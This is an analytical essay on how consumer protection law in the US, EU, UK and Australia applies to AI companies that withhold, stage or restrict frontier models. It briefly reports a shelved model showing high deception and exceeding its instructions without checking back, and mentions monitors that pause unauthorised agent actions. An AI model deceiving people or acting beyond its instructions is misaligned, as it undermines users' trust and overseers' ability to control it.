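# Whether consumer protection law limits AI companies that withhold frontier models from paying customers for safety reasons

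## Ways of withholding a model, and the laws that could object

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to such models to individuals, businesses and software developers. Both companies also keep some of their strongest models, or some of those models' abilities, from paying customers, usually citing safety. "Withholding" covers both keeping a model inside the company and releasing it with some abilities disabled.

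Consumer protection law governs what a business may tell buyers, which terms it may put in a standard contract and what it must deliver for the money. Legislators wrote most of it for ordinary goods and services, such as washing machines, phone plans and gym memberships. No consumer statute in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Australia requires a company to release an AI model. If a company does face legal trouble for withholding one, it will be because what it supplies doesn't match what it sold.

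Statutes that do cover frontier models define them by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that it follows the legal compute thresholds, while the company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. These thresholds matter little to someone who pays for "our most capable model" and wants to know whether a better one exists and whether the plan includes it.

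### How customers pay

Most individuals begin on a free tier. Paid subscriptions renew every month until the customer cancels, and some providers also let customers pay for a year in advance. OpenAI offers Go, Plus and Pro plans to individuals and Business, Enterprise and Edu plans to organisations. Anthropic offers Pro and Max to individuals and Team and Enterprise to organisations. Developers usually pay per use instead, through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. Providers charge them by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates.

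Plans differ in which models they include and how much use they allow. Android Authority reported that when OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 family to the public in July 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got Sol, the strongest of three models, while Free and Go users got the mid-range Terra. In August, OpenAI made Luna, the cheapest of the three, the default for free users (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The list price for developers was $5 per million tokens sent to Sol and $30 per million received, compared with $1 and $6 for Luna.

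A developer buys a named model at a stated price, while a subscriber buys a plan whose contents the provider keeps changing. In its release notes from 26 October 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API*, OpenAI added a model to its paid plans, left the usage limits unchanged and warned that some Plus and Pro users might see the new model instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans in June 2026, but only until 22 June. After that date, according to Tech Brew, subscribers would need usage credits to run it. It is hard to say exactly what such a subscriber has paid for, and much of the legal uncertainty comes from that.

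### Five forms of withholding

Ways of withholding a model differ mainly in how much the customer already had. At one end, a company keeps a finished model for its own staff. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Accounts differ on how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a delay, which suggests that a launch is still to come.

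More such cases seem likely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for in-house use only.

In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small or vetted group first and to other customers later, if at all. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in early September 2026. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first. API developers and subscribers on Plus and higher plans were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

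A company can also release a model to everyone with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 on the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the mechanism, Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of the model itself to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users learn when this happens, and Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. (Answering with a weaker model and keeping quiet about it, or unannounced substitution, would raise a sharper legal problem.)

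The 5% average covers wide differences between users. In a later post, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. A novelist on the same plan might never be rerouted. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra interrupt work instead of rerouting it, as Anthropic's do. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no direct link to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but an API task stops.

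Withdrawal and retirement both take away a model that customers already had. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 under a US government order that it disputed, as Fortune (2026) reported. Retirement is the planned removal of an older model, usually with notice and a successor in place. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The staged releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

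Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. Its staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision largely to cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, a skill as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook it wrote for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model.

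Only organisations could get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, needed a place on an allow-list, and AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

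Anthropic told everyone else, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but said its eventual goal was for users to be able to safely deploy models of that class. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the passage and was among those left out, found the security risks credible and the trade-off reasonable. Fable 5 met part of Anthropic's goal two months later. Access remained split in November 2026, when Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered that model only to vetted organisations and described the publicly available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

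GPT-5.6 was restricted for much less time, and the US government played a larger part in restricting it. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy cited security in asking OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Around 20 companies received the model on 26 June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, and Fortune noted that the company regarded its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

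OpenAI also gave a safety reason of its own for releasing Sol in phases, which was uncertainty about the model's cyber risk. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, but that tests could not capture every way of using or combining the model. In the same post, OpenAI objected that government vetting of this kind keeps the best tools from users and should not become the long-term default. Because OpenAI both regretted the restriction and defended it on safety grounds, there is some doubt about whether it limited access because of the government or its own safety concerns.

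The preview was available only through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company said that it planned general availability "in the coming weeks". Ordinary subscribers waited thirteen days for the public release, which Notebookcheck (2026) dates to 9 July, with Sol on the Plus plan and above. A Plus subscriber whose monthly payment fell on 27 June would have spent the first twelve days of that month without the strongest model that OpenAI had announced, while some 20 companies were using it. OpenAI kept to the plan and rough date in its announcement, so any complaint would depend on what the Plus plan had promised.

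### Four legal routes

A subscriber or regulator who wanted to complain would have to rely on one of four bodies of rules. The broadest bans misleading conduct, meaning statements, omissions or practices likely to give customers a false belief that matters to their choice. A gym breaks this ban if it sells memberships with pictures of a swimming pool that the owner knows will stay shut all year. Versions of the ban appear in the US Federal Trade Commission Act and in three California statutes, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the False Advertising Law (FAL). The EU has its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the UK the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), and Australia the Australian Consumer Law (ACL). An AI company could break the ban through statements or omissions in its plan pages and launch announcements.

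Contract terms are the second route. Suppose a pay-television company sells a year of sport, drops the football in the second month and points to a clause that lets it change the channels at any time. Lawyers call this a variation clause, and nearly every online service has one. The customer can argue that the company broke the contract. If the clause permits the change, the customer can ask a court to strike it out as an unfair term, meaning a standard term that favours the company too heavily at the customer's expense. Statutes in the EU, the UK and Australia allow this. American customers depend more on general contract law, under which courts are less willing to override a clause that the customer accepted.

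Some duties apply whatever the advertisement claimed. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a digital product must match the contract and what buyers may reasonably expect, a requirement known as conformity. The ACL's consumer guarantees have a similar effect. For example, if an update removes the live traffic map from a navigation app halfway through a paid year, the customer may be entitled to a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, even though the app still runs. American law has implied warranties, but they were developed for physical goods and fit online services badly.

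Finally, subscription rules govern how customers join, renew and cancel. They address practices such as letting people subscribe to a magazine online but cancel only by telephone. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers of automatically renewing services to disclose the terms clearly, obtain consent before charging and provide a simple way to cancel. California, the EU and the UK have their own rules. These rules relate to withholding indirectly, because they help determine how easily customers can stop paying if the model that attracted them disappears.

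### Who counts as a consumer

Many of these protections cover only consumers, and the definition of a consumer varies. California's CLRA covers an individual who acquires goods or services for personal, family or household purposes. The EU directives cover an individual acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Under British law, those purposes need only be "wholly or mainly" outside the person's work, which helps people with mixed uses. A translator who pays for Claude Pro mostly to plan holidays and help with a child's homework, but occasionally checks a client's text with it, is probably a consumer in the UK. In the EU, the Digital Content Directive leaves such mixed cases to national law.

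Under the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), a buyer of services is a consumer if the price is A$100,000 or less, whatever the purpose. Above that price, the buyer is a consumer only if the service is of a kind that people ordinarily acquire for personal, domestic or household use. A five-person law firm with a Team plan is therefore a consumer in Australia but not under the other three definitions.

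The Californian, EU and British definitions of a consumer cover only individuals, so they exclude the companies in Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview, as well as any company on a Business, Team or Enterprise plan. A hobbyist who pays for API access can qualify, but most developers cannot, because they build products for sale or tools for an employer. The excluded customers may have far more money at stake than a Plus subscriber when a model becomes unavailable, but they must rely mainly on their contracts.

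The exclusion is not complete. Australia's general ban on misleading conduct also protects businesses, and its rules on unfair terms cover standard contracts with small businesses. California's UCL and FAL do not require a household purpose. The EU's Digital Content Directive can protect free users who provide personal data instead of paying, while the British rules on digital content generally require a price.

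Consumer law therefore protects individual subscribers more than other customers. For them, each form of withholding raises a different question under each legal route.

| Form of withholding | Misleading conduct | Contract terms | Quality and conformity | Subscription rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept internal | Did the company imply that subscribers get its best model? | Did the contract promise any future model? | Could buyers reasonably expect a model that was never on sale? | Did the company take payment on the strength of a coming model? |
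| Staged release | Did the announcement make clear who would have to wait? | Does the plan promise access from launch? | Do "latest models" include previews? | Did customers see the access limits before paying? |
| Blocked abilities | Did the company disclose the blocks and any switch to a weaker model? | How much blocking do the terms allow? | Does the model still do what buyers may expect of it? | Can a customer whose work keeps stopping cancel easily? |
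| Withdrawal after launch | Did advertising for the model continue after it went offline? | Is a variation clause fair if it gives no notice or refund? | Does the remaining service still match the contract? | What happens to months already paid for? |
| Retirement | Did the company already know the end date when it sold the plan? | How much notice do the terms require? | Is the successor an adequate replacement? | Does notice arrive before the next renewal? |

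## When a claim about a plan's models is misleading

All four legal systems treat a sales claim as misleading if sensible customers would take it to mean something untrue. They differ on how many customers must misunderstand it, whether the mistake must affect the purchase, and when a company must volunteer information. Those differences matter for AI plans because a phrase such as "our most advanced models" can be true on one reading and false on another.

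### The American tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, set out three elements of deception in a letter to Congress summarising its past decisions (FTC, 1983) and repeated them in the Federal Register (2016). First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive or that any customer was deceived.

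A reading can be reasonable even if most customers don't share it. Misleading a "significant minority" is enough, and if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable. Silly readings don't count, such as the FTC's example of a few people who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so software developers count as better informed than the general public.

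Materiality is rarely hard to establish here, because the FTC presumes that express claims and information about a product's central characteristics are material. The model is among the most central characteristics of an AI subscription.

California's three statutes share a reasonable consumer test, which is whether a claim could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the customers it targets, acting reasonably in the circumstances. The usual wording comes from a state appeal court's decision in Lavie v. Procter & Gamble (2003). Intent doesn't matter under the UCL or for most of the practices the CLRA bans, although one of those is advertising services "with intent not to sell them as advertised". The FAL applies if the company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the claim was untrue or misleading. A company will seldom be able to argue that it couldn't have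 known this about its own models. In one case about an AI plan, Kahn v. Anthropic, which concerned usage limits, a federal magistrate judge found Claude's advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

Fine print can explain a headline but cannot contradict it. In Williams v. Gerber Products (2008), a federal appeals court held that pictures of fruit on the front of a snack box could mislead parents even though the ingredient list on the side was accurate. In McGinity v. Procter & Gamble (2023), the same court found the shampoo name "Nature Fusion" merely ambiguous, so the back label could clarify it. The FTC also considers whether people will read the fine print. It once accepted the body text of a contest advertisement as correcting the headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text, but it rejected a supermarket's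 disclaimer because hardly anyone would read it. So an AI company can use a table beside the price to explain which models count as "advanced", but a help article cannot correct a headline that promises every model.

Both American tests also allow puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. In Oestreicher v. Alienware (2008), a federal court in California treated boasts that a company's computers were faster, more powerful and more innovative than the competition as puffery. But the FTC refused to excuse as puffery a seller's claim that a television antenna was an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced other exaggerated claims in the same advertisement.

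### Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Section 18 of the ACL bans conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. It has no separate materiality element, and an honest mistake is no defence. The courts consider how ordinary and reasonable members of the audience would understand the conduct as a whole. Section 29 is narrower and covers false or misleading representations on listed subjects, including the standard or quality of services and their performance characteristics, uses or benefits. Both sections easily cover claims about the models in a plan.

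Australian courts give an advertisement's headline a lot of weight. In ACCC v TPG Internet (2013), TPG had advertised broadband at A$29.99 a month, with smaller text explaining that customers also had to rent a home phone line for A$30. The High Court found the "dominant message" misleading, even though the advertisements stated the condition.

Silence about a fact can breach section 18 if the circumstances lead customers to reasonably expect the company to disclose it. The ACL does not count an inadvertent failure to act as conduct, so an omission that nobody at the company noticed may fall outside the ban unless it makes another statement a half-truth.

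In the EU, article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall below professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions. Article 6 covers misleading actions, and article 7 covers misleading omissions. In CHS Tour Services (2013), a travel company's brochure described certain hotels as exclusive to it. The company had signed contracts guaranteeing this, but the hotels broke them. The Court of Justice held that a practice misleading under article 6 is unfair even if the trader was diligent. An AI company whose sales page was wrong because of a mix-up between departments is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

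Article 6 covers false information and accurate information whose overall presentation deceives. It protects the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The claim must be likely to cause that consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. In Trento Sviluppo (2013), a case about a supermarket leaflet for a discounted laptop that a customer could not find in the store, the Court of Justice decided that merely entering a shop can be such a decision. Clicking through to an AI company's subscription page may well qualify too.

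Under article 7, a trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision. Hiding the information or giving it too late counts as leaving it out. Courts allow for the limits of the medium, which gives a radio advertisement more leeway than a web page. The directive also permits ordinary exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally.

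The DMCC Act replaced the British version of these rules in April 2025 and keeps most of their structure. Section 226 covers misleading actions and section 227 covers misleading omissions, and neither depends on intent. The Act is stricter about an "invitation to purchase", which is roughly an advertisement that gives the product and its price. A plan page with a price and a subscribe button is an example. If the seller leaves out information that the Act lists, such as the product's main characteristics, the practice is unfair even without evidence that it would change anyone's decision.

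### What the sales pages promise

Companies describe the same plan differently on pricing pages, in help articles and in launch posts. The wording in the table below comes from OpenAI's *Pricing* and *What is ChatGPT Plus?* for ChatGPT, Anthropic's plan and help pages for Claude, Google's plan and help pages for Gemini, and xAI's *Pricing* for the chatbot Grok.

| Company | Plan and date | Wording | Kind of claim |
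|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Plus, June 2026 | "Advanced reasoning with GPT-5.5 Thinking" | Present range, named model |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Plus, July 2026 | "Use OpenAI's most advanced model" | Present range, superlative |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Plus, June 2026 | "Early access to new features" | Early access |
| Anthropic | Claude Pro, November 2026 | Opus: "Yes"; Fable: "Usage credits" | Present range, named models |
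| Anthropic | Claude Max | "Be among the first to experience new models" | Early access |
| Google | Google AI plans, October 2026 | "Get access to Google's most capable AI models" | Present range, superlative |
| Google | Google AI Ultra | "first access to new models" | Early access |
| xAI | Grok plans, November 2026 | "One subscription. Access to everything." | Mostly puffery |
| xAI | Grok Premium, November 2026 | "Latest Grok models" | Present range |
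| xAI | Grok plan comparison, November 2026 | "Earliest access to all products & models" | Early access |

Few of these claims are pure puffery. xAI puts "Access to everything" above plans that clearly differ, and lists "Latest Grok models" only from the $30 Premium plan upwards. Anyone who compares the plans will discount the slogan. A buyer who reads the headline and picks the $8 plan has a stronger complaint, although a court could still find "everything" too vague to rely on. Anthropic (2025) launched Claude Max with priority access to its newest models, "ensuring you always get the best of Claude". "The best" is vague, but the sentence is more than praise because "always" is tied to a promise about models. Anthropic wrote it before it had a Mythos model that Max subscribers could not use.

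A plan's claims are hardest to dispute when they name specific models. Anthropic's November 2026 comparison table excludes Fable from the free plan, makes it available on Pro only through usage credits, and lets Max and Ultra subscribers spend up to half their weekly limits on it. Mythos is not in the table, so a Max subscriber cannot plausibly claim that the table promised it. In *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast as part of the $500 plan and tells $100 and $200 subscribers that they will not get it.

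A superlative claim about a model is less likely to mislead if the company names the model. Google follows its "most capable AI models" headline with Gemini 4 Argon and notes that the model is available to Pro and Ultra subscribers in select countries. In the post that introduced its Go plan, OpenAI offered Pro customers "our most powerful model, GPT‑5.2 Pro". Readers can see which model each company means, so it is harder to argue that the superlative referred to a different one, though the claim could still be false.

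Descriptions of models also go out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's help article for Plus still described GPT-5.5 as "OpenAI's most advanced model", although OpenAI had already announced the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Probably nobody had updated the article, but none of the four systems requires proof that the company meant to mislead. Someone who subscribed because of that description while Sol was still in limited preview would have had an arguable complaint. Once Plus included Sol, the old description understated what the plan offered.

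An announcement can name both a model and a plan and still leave unclear where subscribers can use the model, as a dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows. 9to5Mac quoted OpenAI as saying that Astra would "become available to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, and Enterprise users". Plus subscribers then received it in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a separate mode for longer tasks, but not in ordinary chat. *Clarification Needed*, a September 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, opened with the argument that the natural reading of "available to all ChatGPT Plus users" included ordinary chat. Other users replied that Work and Codex were enough, or that chat would follow later. One wrote that they had paused their subscription until Astra was definitely live.

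In the thread, paying users disagreed about what one sentence meant, and at least one of them based a purchase on the answer. A court would ask how a reasonable consumer would understand the sentence and whether it was material to the decision to buy. The thread is limited evidence on both questions because it is not a survey, and people who post complaints are hardly typical customers.

Promises of early access are harder to reconcile with staged release. Anthropic kept its offer to let Max subscribers be "among the first" with Fable 5, which they received at launch, but not with Mythos Preview, which no individual subscriber received. Anthropic could answer that the promise only ranks subscribers against each other, putting Max customers ahead of Pro customers when a model is released to individuals. That is a sensible reading of "priority access" in a list of plan benefits. It is harder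 to read xAI's "earliest access to all products & models" that way, because the phrase contains no such limit. Google qualifies part of its promise by offering Ultra members priority access to experimental models "as capacity permits", which covers a shortage of computing power but not a decision to withhold a model because it is dangerous.

### "Access to our most advanced models"

Suppose a company sells a $20 monthly plan as giving "access to our most advanced models". The plan includes Model A. The company's own staff use Model B, which beats Model A on nearly every internal test, and the company has no plans to release it because of its hacking skills. A subscriber who finds out might argue:

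1. "Our most advanced models" is a statement of fact, because the company can rank its own models and does.
2. A significant portion of reasonable buyers take "our models" to mean every finished model that the company has.
3. When the subscriber paid, Model B was finished and more advanced than Model A.
4. The plan did not include Model B, so those buyers believed something false about it.
5. The false belief affected their decision to buy.

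The company may deny premise 1 by calling the phrase puffery, but this defence is weaker than it was for Alienware, which compared its computers with everyone else's. A company comparing its own models has test results for them, and it usually publishes some of these at each launch. The FTC also treats an objective claim as implying that the advertiser has grounds for it.

Premise 3 is easier to challenge than it looks. Training a model produces many intermediate versions, and a high test score does not make one of them a finished product. If a company shelved a model for deceptive behaviour, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it could fairly deny that the model was its "most advanced" in any sense that matters to a subscriber. That answer is weaker if the company's staff have relied on the model every day for months.

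The parties would mostly dispute premise 2. The company would argue that the phrase means the most advanced models on sale. The words "access to" and the price beside them support this reading. So does common experience, since few buyers would think a car maker advertising "our fastest car" meant the prototype on its test track.

Under the FTC's test, however, a company whose own reading is reasonable would still be liable if a significant minority of reasonable buyers took "our most advanced models" to include unreleased ones. A survey of subscribers would be the best evidence of how buyers read the phrase. In California, a judge could dismiss the case before anyone ran a survey if the subscriber's reading seemed implausible on its face. Dismissal is the more likely outcome if Model B is secret.

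Premise 5 is open to the objection that the subscriber could not have bought Model B from anyone, and that Model A may still have been the best model on the market. The best answer is that some customers pay to feel they are at the frontier, or would have preferred a rival that withheld no models. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so a regulator need not prove that the claim mattered to customers unless the company rebuts the presumption. A private plaintiff in California would have to show that they relied on the claim and lost money, usually by overpaying.

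In Australia the subscriber would not need premise 5 to establish a breach of section 18, but would still have to show a loss to get compensation. Section 29 would cover the phrase as a representation about the standard or quality of the service. The subscriber would still need premise 2, and an Australian court would probably read the phrase as the car buyer does.

EU law is less favourable to the subscriber. The average consumer is well informed and circumspect, and so knows that AI companies test models before selling them. The subscriber would also have to show that knowing the truth was likely to change a transactional decision. The result should be the same in Britain. The stricter rule on invitations to purchase adds little, because it concerns the plan's main characteristics and Model B is not part of the plan.

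Publicising Model B can make the sales page more misleading or less. If the company announces Model B as "our most advanced model" while its sales page still offers "our most advanced models", the company has itself given subscribers reason to think the offer includes Model B. But an announcement can also tell buyers that their plan excludes the model. Anyone who had read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, knew that a Claude subscription would not include it. Other buyers may see only a headline about a new model, then go to the pricing page and find the same superlative with no exclusion.

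Selling Model B to a few organisations damages the defence more than publicity does, because the claim is then false even if it means "the most advanced models on sale". Anthropic, for example, has sold its Mythos models to vetted organisations. A company that does this has to argue for a still narrower meaning, "the most advanced models on general sale". Many subscribers would probably accept that reading, but each added qualification makes it less obvious that all of them understood the claim that way.

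### Silence about a stronger model

Even if a cautious company drops the superlative and sells the plan as "access to Model A", its silence about Model B might still mislead customers.

The case for the subscriber begins with the fact that these companies compete on progress, and customers follow launches closely enough to cancel or upgrade over a single model. Only the company knows how far ahead its internal models are. If the gap is as wide as the staff quoted by Mills described, a buyer who thinks the public model is close to the limit of what AI can do is badly mistaken, and the company knows it. California courts sometimes require disclosure when a seller alone knows a material fact, or when it tells only part of the story. The FTC has also found that the circumstances of a sale can deceive buyers even when no particular statement does. In its Peacock Buick case, a dealer sold late-model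 used cars at close to list price without revealing their previous use. The price and the setting led buyers to assume that the cars had not been used in a way likely to reduce their value.

The dealer, though, withheld a fact about the car the customer was buying. Model B's existence does not make Model A any slower or less accurate. In Hodson v. Mars (2018), a federal appeals court refused to require a chocolate maker to disclose on its labels that there was child labour in its supply chain, in part because the labour had nothing to do with the chocolate's function as chocolate. A stronger model elsewhere in the company has even less to do with how the plan works. The company could also point out that phone makers and film studios have better products in development, and that a general duty to reveal them would expose trade secrets and, for a dangerous model, perhaps attract thieves.

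The FTC's general principle also favors the company: "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A subscriber would similarly need evidence that people who buy Model A assume nothing better exists. The company has the better argument on that test. It also has the better argument under Australian law, where the test is whether buyers could reasonably expect to be told, and under EU and British law, where the test is whether they needed the information to decide.

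Silence is riskier when it concerns what the customer is buying, such as when Model A switches to a weaker model for some questions or the company knows that it will remove Model A next month. It is also riskier when it turns a company's statement into a half-truth. A company that advertises "everything we've built, in one plan" cannot defend leaving out Model B by saying that it had no duty to mention it.

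### Which wording creates pressure to release

Naming a plan's models or describing them with ordinary puffery doesn't pressure a company to release others. A superlative such as "our most advanced models" creates some pressure, but the company can relieve it by writing "our most advanced generally available models" or putting the model's name next to the claim. Courts usually respond to a misleading claim by ordering the company to stop making it or to compensate buyers, so the company will nearly always do better to edit the page than to release a model it considers dangerous. Editing the page doesn't help customers who have already paid, which matters most for annual plans.

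Unqualified words such as "all", "everything" and "always" are riskier, because the company then has to argue for exceptions it did not write. Anthropic warns on its pricing page that plans are "subject to change at Anthropic's discretion", but a warning about future changes does not correct a false statement about what the plan includes today.

If a company promises subscribers that they will be "among the first" to get new models, but first shares a model with a few hospitals, banks or security firms, subscribers can object that others got it before them. They can't make that objection if the company keeps the model entirely to itself. Such a promise therefore penalises a cautious staged release more than it penalises keeping the model secret. A company that expects to release models in stages would do better to promise subscribers priority over customers on its other plans.

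## Models never released, or announced and then delayed

If a company finishes a model, keeps it for its own staff and tells buyers nothing about it, subscribers have very little to complain about. Consumer law governs what sellers tell buyers and what they contract to supply. The company can therefore argue that buyers have no right to a model it has neither advertised nor sold.

### Whether anyone has a duty to release a model

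Consumer law can also apply when a company misleads nobody. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as quoted by Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. The FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A subscriber could argue that it is unfair for a company to charge $200 a month for its second-best model while its engineers use the best.

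An unfairness complaint over an unreleased model would probably fail. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Subscribers who dislike the model on offer can cancel, and they are no worse off than if the company had never trained a better one. California courts disagree about how to test unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to customers against the company's reasons, while others look for a policy already set out in a statute. No California statute favours release, and the state's frontier AI law, if anything, weighs against it, since it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

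The CLRA is harder still to use. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4700. Consumers Legal Remedies Act* (2025), a standard jury instruction, plaintiffs must prove that they "acquired, or sought to acquire" a specified product or service. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so the subscriber would have to name the plan instead. The case would then depend on what the company had promised about the plan. In Australia, "conduct" includes refusing to do something, so a refusal to release a model could count as conduct, but section 18 of the ACL applies only if the refusal misleads someone.

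The company's claim not to have advertised the model is the weaker part of its argument, because AI companies often publicise models that they withhold, through test results, risk reports and interviews. Publicity is not always an offer, though, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave subscribers no reason to expect the model. An announced launch date does give customers a reason to expect a model, but an internal date doesn't, because it is not a statement to them. OpenAI's plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 could therefore support a claim only if OpenAI had told customers about it before shelving the model.

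Competition law separately governs whether a powerful company may refuse to deal with a particular customer or rival. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist may usually choose whom it deals with. In Bronner (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant newspaper group had to open its delivery network to a rival only if the network was indispensable, the refusal would eliminate the rival's competition and the group had no objective justification. A start-up whose coding tool competes with OpenAI's might try a refusal-to-deal claim if it lost access to a model. These rules protect competition, so a Plus subscriber could not use them merely to get a better chatbot.

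### Advertising a model without meaning to supply it

A company loses its best argument if it advertises a model to attract customers without intending to supply it. A rule for household goods in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* defines bait and switch as "an alluring but insincere offer" made to switch buyers to something else. For example, a shop might advertise a $300 sofa it doesn't want to sell, then steer visitors to one for $900.

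Section 1770(a)(9) of the CLRA bans advertising goods or services with intent not to sell them as advertised. Paragraph (10), as LegiPlex reproduces it, bans advertising with "intent not to supply reasonably expectable demand", unless the advertisement discloses a limit on quantity. The FAL similarly bans statements made as part of a "plan or scheme with the intent not to sell" as advertised. Violating the FAL is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011).

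All three provisions require intent. A company that advertised a model it planned to release, then changed its mind, did not intend to withhold it when it placed the advertisement. Paragraph (10) could matter more for staged releases. If a company invites every subscriber to try a model but has reserved it for 200 of them, it does not intend to meet the demand it can expect. It is unclear whether a rule about who gets access counts as a limit on "quantity", so the company would be wise to publish both the number of places and the conditions for access.

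Australia's rule on bait advertising does not depend on intent. Section 35 of the ACL applies to goods or services advertised "at a specified price". The Federal Register of Legislation (2025), the government's official database, gives two rules:

- A company must not advertise if there are reasonable grounds for believing that it can't supply at that price for a reasonable period and in reasonable quantities, and it knows or ought to know of those grounds.
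- Once it has advertised, it must offer the product at that price for a reasonable period and in reasonable quantities.

What counts as reasonable depends partly on the nature of the advertisement. Anthropic published prices for Mythos Preview but made clear that only selected organisations could buy it, so the advertisement did not invite ordinary developers to order. A company that listed a price for all developers while expecting its safety team to admit only fifty would be at legal risk.

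Section 36 covers payment and is the stricter provision for companies that use an upcoming model to sell subscriptions. A company must not take money if it intends to supply nothing or something "materially different", or if it should know that it probably can't supply on time. Once paid, it must supply "all the goods or services" within the period it specified, or within a reasonable time if it didn't specify one. An honest company can break this last duty just by being late. It has a defence if the cause was beyond its control and it took reasonable precautions, or if the customer agrees to accept a replacement.

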